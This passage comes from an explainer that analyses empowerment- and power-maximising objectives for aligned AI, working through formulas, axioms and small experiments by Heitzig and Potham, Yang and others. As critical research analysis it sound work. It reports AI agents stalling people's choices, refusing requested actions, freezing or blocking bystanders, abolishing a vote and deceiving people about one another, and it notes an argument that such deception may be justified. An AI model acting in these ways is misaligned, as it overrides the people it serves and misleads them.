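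Byrnes's more basic objection is that people want fun, beauty, friendship and love for their own sake, and want power partly as a way of getting them. In a comment on Cannell's post, he says the same about avoiding suffering. Cannell replies that many of these things also make people more powerful, so an AI that aims to increase people's power would tend to preserve them. Byrnes expects this to stop being true once a capable AI looks for the most effective route to power. For example, a system of automated contracts might coordinate people better than trust and friendship do. An AI that aimed only to increase people's power could then have a reason to remove their desire for friendship. People might be more powerful as a result, but Byrnes would still think it a terrible loss.

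Cannell suggests giving the AI a deadline: it could aim for people to have as much power as possible in 2048, regardless of how they use it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this fixed goal would avoid his objection about "later". But the AI would still resist earlier choices that would leave people with less power in 2048, and this goal alone would give it no reason to help anyone afterwards.

For this reason, Cannell would also have the AI learn people's discount rates and short-term wants, which he thinks are much easier to learn than their long-term values. This explains the "almost" in his title and makes the proposal more sensible, but it also brings back part of the inference problem. Learning what someone wants for dinner may well be easy, but many of the choices that reduce people's options, such as having a child, aren't about short-term wants.

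### Using an option usually closes others

Marrying, retiring and having a child all rule out some futures, and people often want these things more than the alternatives. A commenter on Cannell's post adds the examples of tourists who ride in a submarine and environmentalists who let someone tie them to a tree. They give up control for a while because the activity requires it.

Suppose the person in the hall has to stay in whichever room they enter. They have 2 bits of empowerment in the hall and 0 bits afterwards. A robot whose reward at each step is the person's current empowerment collects 20 bits if they hesitate for ten steps, but only 6 if they go in after three. Locking a door would reduce the robot's reward, but persuading the person to think it over a little longer would increase it.

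Du and colleagues' copilot did something similar when it hovered instead of letting the player land. Cannell replies that the game was too short. If the craft could run out of fuel and the pilot could do other things after landing, landing safely would also be the best way to preserve options. This is a good answer for landing because the pilot's options open up again afterwards. But someone who retires to a small village may never get their old options back, and may not want them.

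Cannell also argues that much of this spending exchanges one kind of power for another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social support, and the submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone is an exception. The exchange argument is plausible for many everyday choices, but it can make almost anything look like an investment. A couple may have a child knowing that they will have less money, sleep and freedom to travel, and an AI would misunderstand them if it approved only because the child might support them in old age.

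The hardest case is a person who no longer wants to live. Cannell accepts that an AI concerned only with someone's empowerment would never support their choice to die, and he thinks a well-aligned AI should prevent suicide anyway. Another commenter objects that several countries allow euthanasia and that it is sometimes the moral choice. Measuring empowerment can't help settle this dispute, because death leaves a person with none, whatever their reasons for wanting to die.

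An impact penalty could count only the losses that the AI causes, which would give the AI no reason to stop someone from resigning. But if the person asked it to send the resignation letter, the AI would be causing the loss and would have a reason to refuse. Designers could make an exception for losses that a person requests, but the AI would then need to recognise when someone really means the request, and it can't determine that by counting reachable futures.

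### Do people seek empowerment?

Some evidence suggests that people look for things that open up further possibilities. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle and colleagues analysed 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, who start with four elements and combine them to make as many as 720 objects. Players tried combinations that were likely to work, but they also favoured objects that would help them make many more. This preference disappeared in a version without recognisable objects, so players probably used their knowledge of the real world to judge what an object might lead to. The study treated an object's empowerment as the number of further objects it could help create, which is simpler than the information-theoretic definition.

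*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan and colleagues, 2025) compared adults, children and AI agents in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. People who made more progress tended to encounter more varied situations and have higher empowerment. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. This correlation doesn't show that players were seeking empowerment, because new tools let a player do more whatever their reason for making them.

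Neither result shows that people want empowerment for its own sake. Byrnes notes that people often do things that increase their power without aiming to. A fear of heights keeps them alive, and a quick temper may discourage others from cheating them. The games also don't test the harder question of whether people would give up options for something they want more. In Little Alchemy 2, using an element doesn't use it up, so players can keep collecting possibilities without having to give any up.

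## How can power be measured as the ability to reach goals?

Foster's count and Kreps's formula both need a list of what a person might come to want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that uses a similar list and the chance that the person would get each thing on it if they tried. Its August 2026 revision derives more of the formula from axioms. Both versions start with one person at one moment, then combine the power of many people over long periods.

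### What the robot needs to know

The robot needs a *world model*, which gives the possible states of the world, everyone's possible actions and the probability of each next state. It needs a *goal family*, the set of goals the person might have. Each goal is a set of states, so "be in room B" is the set of all states in which the person is there. The robot also needs a model of how the person would act given each goal, which can include habits, slips and false beliefs.

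For each goal in the family, the robot works out what the person would do if they had that goal, and what would happen as a result. It doesn't try to guess which goal the person really has, and because it can't tell, its own policy must be the same for every goal. If the robot plans to unlock only door A, the person can reach only room A, even if the robot would have unlocked door B for someone it knew wanted room B.

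The person's *goal-attainment capability*, *C*(*s*, *g*), is their discounted chance of reaching goal *g* from state *s*. The robot computes it step by step:

- If *s* already belongs to *g*, the capability is 1.
- If *s* doesn't belong to *g* and nothing more can happen, it is 0.
- Otherwise, it is γ × the average of *C*(*s*′, *g*) over the possible next states *s*′.

Suppose the person wants a book from a cupboard in room B. The door opens onto room B with probability 0.7 and otherwise onto a dead end, and the cupboard always opens. With γ = 0.9, their capability in room B is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the hall it is 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0) ≈ 0.57.

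*Individual power* combines these numbers over the whole goal family:

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is above 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. If the four rooms are the goals and we ignore delay, four reliable doors give a capability of 1 for each room, so the person's power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each door works with probability 0.7, each capability is 0.7, which becomes 0.7² = 0.49 with ζ = 2. The four values sum to 1.96, so the person's power is log₂ 1.96, or about 0.97 bits.

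These figures leave out Heitzig and Potham's *coverage* rule, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal. Under this rule, there would have to be a goal that the person attains just by standing in the hall. If "be in the hall" were a fifth goal, the reliable doors would give log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Heitzig and Potham also drop the rule when they compare their measure with empowerment.

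### What the axioms settle

Capability must satisfy six axioms. It must depend only on the probabilities of what happens. It must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and 1 only once they have reached it. The other three axioms specify how current capability depends on the possible capabilities one step later.

The six axioms require only that the robot transform the next-step capabilities in some way, average them, and transform the result again, which is a weaker condition than the recursion above. For example, the robot could square the next-step capabilities, take the square root of their average and multiply by γ. This also meets all six axioms, but an even chance would count as 0.71 before discounting instead of 0.5. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest form for practical reasons, and we can read capability as a discounted probability because of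 that choice, not because of the axioms.

The axioms for individual power settle more of the formula:

| Requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The labels of goals don't matter, a rise in any capability raises power, a goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which state ranks higher, and unreachable goals add nothing | A sum over goals of some increasing function of capability |
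| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | The function curves upwards |
| Shrinking all capabilities by the same factor never changes which state ranks higher | The function is *C*^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power over two unrelated situations adds up | The logarithm |

Under the last requirement, someone who can choose one of four rooms in one building (2 bits) and one of eight films in another (3 bits) has 5 bits of power.

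Because of the first row, the measure treats all goals as equally important. If every capability is 0 or 1, individual power is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals, so Sen's objection about walking and hopping applies again.

The second row expresses a preference for reliability. With ζ = 2, two rooms that the person can certainly reach give 1 bit, while four rooms that they can reach half the time each give 0 bits in total. With ζ = 1, the two cases would tie. Many people would share this preference, but it can work against keeping options open. If someone has a 50% chance of reaching each of two rooms, a robot can raise their power by changing the chances to 90% for one room and 10% for the other.

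The axioms don't fix ζ at 2. Heitzig and Potham argue for that value mainly by symmetry. Someone who can pick any of *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits of power. If chance picks instead, with every outcome equally likely, they have (1 − ζ) × log₂ *k* bits, which is −log₂ *k* when ζ = 2. This is a fairly weak reason for choosing a number that affects behaviour so much. The argument also relies on dropping coverage, because under coverage the person always attains at least one goal, so their power can't be negative.

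### Power and empowerment in the same hall

| Situation | Empowerment | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reliable doors | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Four doors that work with probability 0.7 | 0.64 | 1.49 | 0.97 |
| Two doors and two rooms, same reliability | 0.12 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| Every door opens onto one of four rooms at random | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Every door opens onto room A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
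| Four reliable doors, but the person opens a wrong one 30% of the time | 2 | 1.49 | 0.97 |

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment under narrow conditions: one person makes a single choice, the goals are exactly the possible outcomes, the person always picks the best action for their goal, and ζ = 1. In the middle column, the first five rows meet these conditions. The last row doesn't, because the person makes mistakes, and their power is lower than their empowerment.

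For larger ζ, the proof gives a weaker lower bound on power, the maximum of *I*(*A*; *S*) − (ζ − 1) × *H*(*S* | *A*). This is mutual information with a deduction for outcomes the person's action leaves uncertain. With four unreliable doors and ζ = 2, the bound is 0.64 − 1.36 = −0.71 bits, too far below the actual 0.97 to be informative. Power at ζ = 2 can fall below ordinary empowerment, as it does in the third row. Heitzig and Potham conjecture, but haven't proved, that similar inequalities hold when people make several choices in a row.

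Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction. If a person gets what they want 70% of the time, an onlooker who sees where they end up can guess their goal correctly at least 70% of the time. The person's actions must carry enough information to make this possible, which sets a minimum on their empowerment. For the four unreliable doors, with ζ = 1, this minimum is 0.64 bits, which equals the person's empowerment. The bound assumes that no outcome satisfies two goals, but not that the person is rational.

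Empowerment and individual power can still rank situations differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes, all of which were goals. On average, a rational person had 0.59 bits of empowerment and 1.23 bits of individual power at ζ = 1. Within groups of 50 situations, the two measures ranked a pair of situations in the same order about 79% of the time (a rank correlation of 0.58). The rankings would probably match less often in realistic settings, where many outcomes matter to nobody.

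The fourth and fifth rows of the table show a weakness of individual power as a measure. In both, the person cannot affect where they end up. But with ζ = 2, a robot that rewires the hall so that every door leads to room A raises their power by two bits, because one certain outcome counts for more than four unlikely ones. Empowerment is zero in both cases, which seems more accurate.

### Offering a menu

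Heitzig and Potham work out what a robot using their measure would do in several small examples. One concerns how many options to offer. They assume that a person facing *k* options picks the one they want with this probability:

*e*ᵝ ÷ (*e*ᵝ + *k* − 1)

β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 they pick at random, and with higher values they make fewer mistakes. Each new option adds a goal they could reach but makes every goal a little harder to pick correctly. Individual power is highest at about

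*k* = (*e*ᵝ − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this comes to 19 options. The person has about 1.60 bits with four options, 2.40 with 19 and 1.51 with 100. A robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding options, because empowerment doesn't take mistakes into account.

With 19 options, this person picks the wrong one 47% of the time, compared with less than 5% with two options, so Heitzig and Potham's description of the result as a menu that doesn't overwhelm people seems generous. The formula implies that the error rate at the best menu size is roughly 1/ζ, so with ζ = 2 the robot adds options until people get about half their choices wrong. Raising ζ to 3 reduces the menu to nine or ten options and the error rate to about 30%. The model also treats every wrong option as equally tempting and ignores how the menu is organised, although good organisation helps people find books in libraries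 with millions of them.

### Asking again

In another example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, but gives the wrong order with probability ε. The robot decides in advance how many matching orders in a row it will require, *k*, and commits to acting once it has received them. If the orders don't match, they start again. The person's capability for whichever task they want is

γᵏ*p* ÷ (1 − γᵏ*q*)

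Here *p* = (1 − ε)ᵏ is the chance that all *k* orders are right, and *q* = 1 − *p* − εᵏ is the chance that they don't match. With an error rate of 10% and γ = 0.99, the capability is 0.891 if the robot acts on one order, 0.964 if it requires two and 0.958 if it requires three. The robot therefore asks for confirmation once. This raises the chance that it ends up doing the right task from 90% to almost 99%, but adds a short delay.

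The best number of orders for the robot to wait for before obeying depends on small details. The 2025 version gave an answer of three for the same figures, because its formula didn't discount the first round. If the person is less patient, with γ = 0.9, the robot obeys the first order. The robot can also ask fewer questions when the person makes more mistakes, because a very error-prone person will often fail to confirm a correct order.

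The calculation assumes that the robot cares only about the person's power at that moment. If it also cared about the person's later power, it would have another reason to delay, because carrying out an order can remove the choice between goals. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to obey eventually, since the person couldn't reach either goal if it never did. In the example, though, the robot obeys because it has committed itself to doing so.

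In an example from the 2025 version, a robot concerned with people's later power must decide whether to give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it ends nearly all the others. If the person can otherwise reach about 100 goals and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, it provides the pill only if the chance of their taking it at any step is below about one in a million. That may be right for a coma pill, but the calculation would be much the same for any choice that permanently closes off most others, whatever the person's reasons for wanting it.

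### Labelling the buttons

A person can do more with a robot if they know how it will respond. In an example from the 2025 version, a robot can perform task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. The robot can commit to a meaning for each button, leave them unlabelled, or ignore the person and do A. With ζ = 2, the results are:

| What the robot does | Capability for A and for B | Power |
|---|---|---|
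| Labels the buttons, and the person presses the right one 90% of the time | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.70 bits |
| Does A straight away | 1 and 0 | 0 bits |
| Responds to the buttons but leaves them unlabelled | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 bit |

The robot labels the buttons if the person would press the right one more than about 71% of the time. Empowerment gives the robot no reason to label them, because unlabelled buttons that work reliably already provide 1 bit of empowerment.

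In the 2025 version, the person expects the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham make this assumption to give the robot a reason to commit, and say it isn't meant to be realistic. The two-button result doesn't depend on the assumption, because a person who thought both responses equally likely would also press at random.

The 2026 paper proves a more general result for one fully rational person and a robot that always picks the best action. If the robot can commit to any plan, it does at least as well by committing immediately to the plan it would have followed anyway. Its behaviour is the same, but the person can prepare for it. The proof assumes that the robot can't break the commitment and that the person understands it.

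A real robot's plan would be too complicated to explain in full. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot with only a few buttons could sort the goal family into as many groups as it has buttons, then assign the best plan for each group to its own button. People could use the robot like an ordinary tool, and it would never have to guess which group their goal was in.

### Why maximise only softly

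Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to choose the highest-scoring action every time. They use *soft maximisation*, in which better actions are only more likely:

probability of an action ∝ 2 to the power of (*b* × *Q*)

*Q* is the long-term human power, in bits, that the robot expects after an action, and *b* sets how strongly the robot favours actions with higher *Q*. If one action's *Q* is one bit higher than another's, the robot is twice as likely to choose it when *b* = 1 and 32 times as likely when *b* = 5. When *b* = 0, the robot chooses at random, and as *b* grows, it gets closer to always choosing the action with the highest *Q*.

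The AI does not maximise the score fully because the score may be wrong. In a talk also titled *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig says that a full maximiser would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its world model and this definition of power. If the world model contains an error, or the definition leaves out something important, full maximisation will tend to select actions that score well because of the flaw.

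Soft maximisation doesn't help much if the error is large. If a mistake makes a harmful action look ten bits better than a harmless one, a robot with *b* = 1 is still 1,024 times as likely to choose the harmful one. The method works best when errors are small and many actions have similar scores.

Randomness is also risky. With *b* = 5, about once in a thousand decisions, the robot chooses an action two bits worse than the best one. Over a thousand such decisions, the robot will more likely than not choose such an action at least once, which could be disastrous if the action can't be undone.

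The 2025 version gives an example in which a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches. It hands over the switches that people can read and keeps the rest, because passing on switches that nobody can use would only cause delay. The robot therefore gains more power than the person without aiming to. If some of the switches could destroy the world, a softly maximising robot might flip one by mistake, so the more of these dangerous switches there are, the sooner it should stop opening boxes. Heitzig and Potham suggest planning with a low *b*, so that the robot expects to make mistakes, and acting with a higher one, so that it makes fewer.

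### What could go wrong with the inputs

The model of the person may be the hardest part to get right, since nobody can infer it from behaviour alone. Heitzig and Potham suggest modelling decisions as a mixture of habit and imperfect calculation, with β varying from one situation to another. As a good side effect, this would give the robot a reason to bring people into situations where they decide well.

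But a model that overestimates a person could leave them much worse off. Suppose the robot in the menu example assumes that β is 5 when it is really 3. It offers 147 options and calculates that the person has 5.2 bits. The person actually finds what they want only 12% of the time and has 1.1 bits, less than they would have with four options. The robot's score doesn't reveal the error because it is calculated from the same model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly warn that their bound applies to real people only as far as the model describes them accurately.

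The goal family can distort the result even if everything else is right. Suppose a designer lists four goals for room A (sitting by the window, at the desk, on the sofa and by the fire) and one for each of the other three rooms. If the robot has to lock either door A or the other three, keeping A open scores 2 bits and keeping the others open scores 1.58 bits. The robot therefore locks the other three doors, only because the designer described room A in more detail.

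Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest treating every state in the world model as a goal, so that designers don't have to write a list, but the result would then depend on how finely the world model divides up each room. They also hope to draw the family of goals from language models, which have learned what people generally want without needing data on any individual. A robot could still make the score meaningless if it had any influence over the family of goals.

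The robot could also give each goal a weight and update it as it learns about the person. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a middle ground between their approach and assistance games. A patient's recovery could then count for more than the position of a kettle, but a robot that became too confident about the weights might neglect goals the person took up later.

### The evidence so far

The results on menus, confirmation and commitment are proofs about very small models, with some numbers found by calculation. Many of the broader claims are expectations. For example, in the 2026 paper Heitzig and Potham expect, without formal analysis, that the robot will follow social norms such as driving on the usual side of the road, because people can reach more of their goals when others behave predictably. They also say that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped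 those people reach their goals.

The 2025 version contains the only experiment. A simulated person in a small grid wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, which only the robot could open. The program first learned how the person would try to reach each open square, and then trained the robot to raise the person's power over all those goals, with ζ = 2 and *b* rising to 5. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it had not been told which square the person wanted.

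This experiment shows that a program can learn from the objective, at least in a very small world. It didn't compare the objective with any alternatives, so it isn't evidence that the objective is better than they are. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper had already learned to hold a door open using a simpler reward. The robot also had a good model of the person, because the model came from training in the same grid. The experiment didn't test large menus, mistaken orders or commitments, which are the cases where this measure's predictions differ from empowerment's.

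Larger tests may be difficult. Heitzig and Potham have sketched a version that uses neural networks, but they were unsure whether the robot's part of the training would settle on a stable answer. The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper. It also calls for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail, including training that produces "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world.

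## Whose power counts when an AI affects many people?

In almost all the experiments so far, the assistant had one person to help and nobody else was nearby. Yang and colleagues added a bystander in Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated grids where an assistant serves a user and the bystander moves around alongside them. Boxes can block anyone's way, and the assistant can move them. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, score a point on arrival and then head for a new one. Neither person's points depend on the other's, so they compete only for room to move.

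The assistant can't see the goals. Its reward at each step is the user's effective empowerment. To find out what this costs the bystander, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, with discounting, and compare it with the total under a reference assistant that moves at random:

loss = bystander's total with the reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

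A loss of zero doesn't mean that the bystander is as well off as they would be alone, because a random assistant can get in the way too. The estimate also misses some threats. In each state, the program tries each of the bystander's possible first moves, has everyone, including the assistant, move at random afterwards, and checks how well the first move predicts where the bystander ends up. This detects a box in a doorway, but not an assistant that is about to push one there.

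### A box in the hallway

The first experiments used hand-designed grids in which the user started out trapped in a corner. Four kinds of assistant all reduced the bystander's empowerment:

| What the assistant could do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Push and pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box into the bystander's way out of a hallway and never pulled it back |
| Only push them | It helped the user less, but harmed the bystander about as much |
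| Move any box from a distance | It still harmed the bystander, although it had no body to get in the way |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

In the first case, the assistant would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without touching the box. Its reward did not favor that option because it did not depend on the bystander.

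Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the goals and a key that people had to collect. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the assistant couldn't push the box there. This suggests that the harm comes mostly from narrow passages that the assistant can close, and much less from what the two people want.

The revised paper also uses a program to generate layouts. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment harmed the bystander in 27–56% of these, depending on the conditions. An assistant that used goal inference did so more often, in 49–96%. Neither range is an estimate of how often this would happen in a home or an office, because the program puts some boxes around the user and keeps the rest off the bystander's path, so the user has a lot to gain and the bystander has a lot to lose.

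A theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which the bystander must lose. Suppose the trained assistant makes ten more moves that help the user but harm the bystander than the reference assistant does, and each takes at least 0.2 bits from the bystander. If everything else the assistant does gives back at most 1 bit, the bystander loses at least 1 bit overall. The theorem is little more than careful addition, but designers can use it to decide which moves to look for.

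The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 harmful layouts, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also scored more points. But the user scored significantly fewer than with an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment, which the person paying for the assistant may not accept. The assistant also has to know what every bystander can do, which gets harder as the number of bystanders grows.

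### When one person's gain is another's loss

In the hallway, a better assistant could have spared the bystander without disadvantaging the user, but some conflicts have no such solution. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how personal assistants affect third parties, describes families who share an AI system. Parents can read their children's histories, screen their prompts or insist on being asked first. The parents gain exactly the control over the child's use of the system that the child loses. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the right to be forgotten, which empowers the person who wants a page erased but disempowers those who would publish it or search for it. The paper leaves open how to decide between them.

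Adding up people's power in bits is a poor way to decide whose power counts. The total is the same whether two people have 1 bit each or one has 2 bits and the other has none. An AI maximizing this total would also take away one person's last choice, cutting their options from two to one, if that raised another person's options from 1,000 to 2,100.

Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that counts the first few bits for much more than later ones. If *I* is each person's individual power, the *present aggregate power* of everyone is

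*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × *I*)

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi), which must be above zero, sets how strongly the formula opposes inequality. It may help to think of each person's term in the sum as a shortfall. With ξ = 1, someone with no choice has a shortfall of 1, someone with 1 bit has 0.5, and someone with 2 bits has 0.25. The robot raises *P* by reducing the total. Two people with 1 bit each have a total of 1, while 2 bits and 0 bits make 1.25, so the formula prefers the equal split.

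Most of this follows from axioms. The score must not depend on who is who, and people whose power doesn't change must not affect which of two situations ranks higher. These requirements give a sum over people. Shrinking everyone's chances by the same factor must not change the ranking either, which leaves only a few possible shapes for each person's term. Of these, only the shape above ensures that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one always improves the score. Its terms can't fall below zero, which limits how much the robot can improve the score by making one person more powerful.

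### Protecting someone's last choice

Because of that limit, some losses can't be offset. Suppose one person and *k* others each have 1 bit, and the robot could take the first person's bit and use it to help the others.

- Before, each of the *k* + 1 people has a shortfall of 2^(−ξ), so the total is (*k* + 1) ÷ 2^ξ.
- Afterwards, the first person's shortfall is 1. The others' shortfalls can get very small but never reach zero, so the total is above 1.

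If *k* + 1 is at most 2^ξ, the total started at no more than 1, and the change makes things worse however much the others gain. So the protection holds against *k* others as long as *k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1, which allows one other person when ξ = 1 and seven when ξ = 3.

The protection stops abruptly at that number. With ξ = 3 and eight others, the total before is 9 ÷ 8 = 1.125. If each of the eight goes from two options to five, the total afterwards is 1 + 8 ÷ 125 = 1.064, which is lower, so the robot takes away the ninth person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham worry that their axioms may seem to penalize inequality to an extreme degree, and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. But most people wouldn't call something a right if it could be overridden to give eight others a moderate benefit.

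Raising ξ protects individuals better, but it can also lead the robot to impose large losses on everyone else for a tiny gain to the worst-off person. To protect one person against everyone else alive, ξ has to be about 33. Suppose the worst-off person has 1 bit of power and everyone else has 10. With ξ = 33, the robot would cut everyone else from 10 bits to 3 (from 1,024 options to eight) if this gave the worst-off person an extra hundredth of a bit. No value of ξ seems to give both a firm minimum for each person and sensible trades above it, so designers might do better to add the minimum as a separate rule.

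As long as a loss doesn't take away a person's last choice, modest gains for someone else can make up for it. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 and calculate that if someone with many options loses one, two extra options for an equally powerful person make up for it. If the person gaining options starts with twice as many as the person losing one, it takes five.

### Adding up moments and possible futures

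A robot also has to compare power now with power later, and a safe plan with a gamble. Heitzig and Potham apply the same kind of formula twice more:

*L* = −log₂ of the average of (Σ γᵗ × 2^(−η × *P*))^ρ

The sum runs over future steps *t*, and the average over possible futures. γ is the robot's own discount factor, η (eta) sets how much the robot dislikes power that rises and falls over time, and ρ (rho) sets how much it dislikes uncertainty. If η and ρ are both 1 and we ignore discounting, two steps with *P* = 1 contribute 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while one step at 0 and one at 2 contribute 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the robot prefers the steady course. For the same reason, it prefers a certain *P* of 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2. The axioms don't require either preference, and they also allow versions that are neutral or favour ups and downs. Heitzig and Potham deliberately chose the cautious versions.

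The order of the steps also matters. The formula combines power across people at each moment, then across moments. Suppose one person has 2 bits of power and another has none. If they swap places every day, each day's *P* is the same as if they never swapped, because *P* doesn't depend on which person has the power. Taking turns therefore scores the same as permanent domination. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first calculates each person's power over their lifetime and then combines the results across people. With ξ = 2 and η = 1, that version gives taking turns a higher score. They combine across people first for practical reasons, one being that the result can serve as a step-by-step reward in training.

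They also suggest using the long-term score as a limit. An assistant would serve its own user, but could not take any action it expected to leave people with less aggregate power than they have now. This limit might not have protected the bystander in the hallway. If the user goes from 0 bits to 3 and the bystander drops from 2 to 1, the total shortfall falls from 1.25 to 0.625 with ξ = 1, so the limit would allow a lasting change of this kind.

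Heitzig and Potham's one experiment had a single person in it, so it didn't test the parts of the formula that compare people. The November 2026 work by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also pairs a robot with one human. For now, the only way to test the aggregate is to work through examples.

### Splitting resources

When a robot divides a fixed amount of something between two people, an equal split scores best if each extra unit adds the same number of bits, or fewer and fewer. If later units add more than earlier ones, the robot may give everything to one person. In an example from the 2025 version, a share *m* of the total gives someone *m*² bits. With ξ = 1, an equal split leaves each person with 0.25 bits and a total shortfall of 1.68, while giving one person everything lowers the shortfall to 1.5. The equal split scores better again once ξ reaches 4. Concentrating resources isn't always unfair,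 since half a dose of a medicine each may help nobody, but a formula that penalises inequality of power can still give a better score to great inequality of wealth.

An objective that penalises inequality can also give the robot a reason to lie. In another example, two people can each insist or yield. If one insists and the other yields, the first is certain to reach their goal and the second has a one-third chance. If both yield, each has a three-quarters chance. If their beliefs about each other are correct, one insists and the other yields. If the robot lets each believe that the other will insist, both yield, and the total shortfall (with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1) drops from 10 to about 3.6. Heitzig and Potham think the better total might justify the deception. They also suggest penalising the robot for differences between people's beliefs about one another and the truth.

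### Power over other people

Heitzig and Potham say they have not studied people's ability to affect one another's power, and their example about money shows why this gap matters. In it, other agents each control one feature of the world and decide it by coin toss unless someone pays them to make a particular choice. Each payment therefore buys the payer about one bit of power. If those agents are people, they can lose choices of their own, and the example does not count that loss.

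Including everyone the AI affects raises a harder problem, because a goal can be any condition of the world, such as "the other person is in room A." Someone who can lock another person in either of two rooms can attain two more goals, so the formula adds the jailer's gain even as it subtracts the prisoner's loss. Designers could exclude goals about other people, but that would also exclude much of what teachers, nurses and voters do. They would need to distinguish influence that people accept from influence that overrides them, and measuring power in bits or by reachable states doesn't show the difference.

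Voting is a useful test because no single voter should have much power. Five people vote on whether a shared light stays on or off, and these two outcomes are the only goals. The robot doesn't know what anyone else wants, so when it calculates one person's power, it treats the other four votes as coin tosses. A voter gets their way if at least two of the other four agree, which has a probability of 11/16, or about 0.69. With ζ = 2, each voter's power is log₂(2 × 0.69²) ≈ −0.08 bits. If the robot abolishes the vote and leaves the light on for good, everyone can attain one goal for certain and the other not at all, which gives each person 0 bits, so the robot would abolish the vote. With 101 voters, each person's power under the vote is about −0.78 bits, so abolishing it would increase power even more. With ζ = 1 the robot would keep the vote, so the fault lies in the extra weight the formula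 gives to reliable outcomes.

Any three of the five voters can decide together about the light, but the individual figures leave this power out. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring the *collective power* of every group in the same way, using goals the group might share, and basing *P* on all the groups. For the light, with ξ = 1, the 31 possible groups have a total shortfall of about 20 under the vote and 31 without it, so the robot would now keep the vote. But the number of groups doubles with each new person, and 30 people form more than a billion. Most of those groups could never agree on anything or even find one another. To leave those out, the robot would need to know which people can act together. An AI that quietly made it harder for people to act together would take away power that barely shows up in the individual scores.

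### Who is on the list

The formula sums over a list of people, so that list has to be settled first. Heitzig and Potham expect trouble over who counts as human and over population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. In their formula, each person with less than infinite power adds a shortfall, so adding that person to the list lowers the score. With ξ = 1, one person with 2 bits of power gives *P* = 2, and two such people give *P* = 1. A robot that could influence births would therefore score each one as a loss.

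Killing someone worsens the score if the dead stay on the list with 0 bits, but killing anyone improves it if the dead are removed from the list. Using the average shortfall instead of the total would make the birth of a typical person neutral, but removing someone with less power than average would still improve the score.

The same thing happens with time, because every future moment adds to the sum. With γ = 0.9 and the other parameters at 1, a person who keeps 2 bits forever gives *L* ≈ −1.3. If the calculation stops after the first moment, *L* is 2. If a designer treated human extinction as the end of the calculation, the robot would prefer extinction. The designer can avoid this by continuing the calculation after extinction with everyone at 0 bits, much as Heitzig and Potham did in 2025 for a person in a permanent coma. This is easy to do once the problem is noticed, but the axioms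 don't require it.

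## Can a high score hide powerlessness?

If the robot swaps the rooms behind the four doors, the person still has as many doors and rooms as before, so a measure that counts only what they can affect will not change. The score will be misleading even if the robot never threatens anyone, influences what they want, or changes its policy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study errors of this kind with a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which lies between individual power and empowerment and measures how much an onlooker learns about a person's goal from what happens.

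### What an onlooker can learn

The onlooker has a list of goals, considers them equally likely, and watches the person:

goal revelation = *H*(*G*) − *H*(*G* | *X*)

*G* is the person's goal and *X* is the sequence of states that follows. In the hall with four reliable doors, the onlooker starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal and has none left once the person enters a room, so goal revelation is 2 bits. If the person instead picks a door at random, goal revelation is 0, although their effective empowerment is still 2 bits.

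Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the quantities always come in this order:

a minimum set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ effective empowerment ≤ empowerment

Empowerment is the maximum possible effective empowerment. Revelation can't exceed effective empowerment, because a goal affects the world only through what the person does. Individual power sets the same minimum on revelation as on empowerment, because an onlooker can guess that people wanted what they got.

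So if people can reach their goals, the other scores can't be very low. The reverse isn't true, because empowerment can be high when revelation is zero, and revelation can be high when nobody gets what they want.

### Nine bits of useless switches

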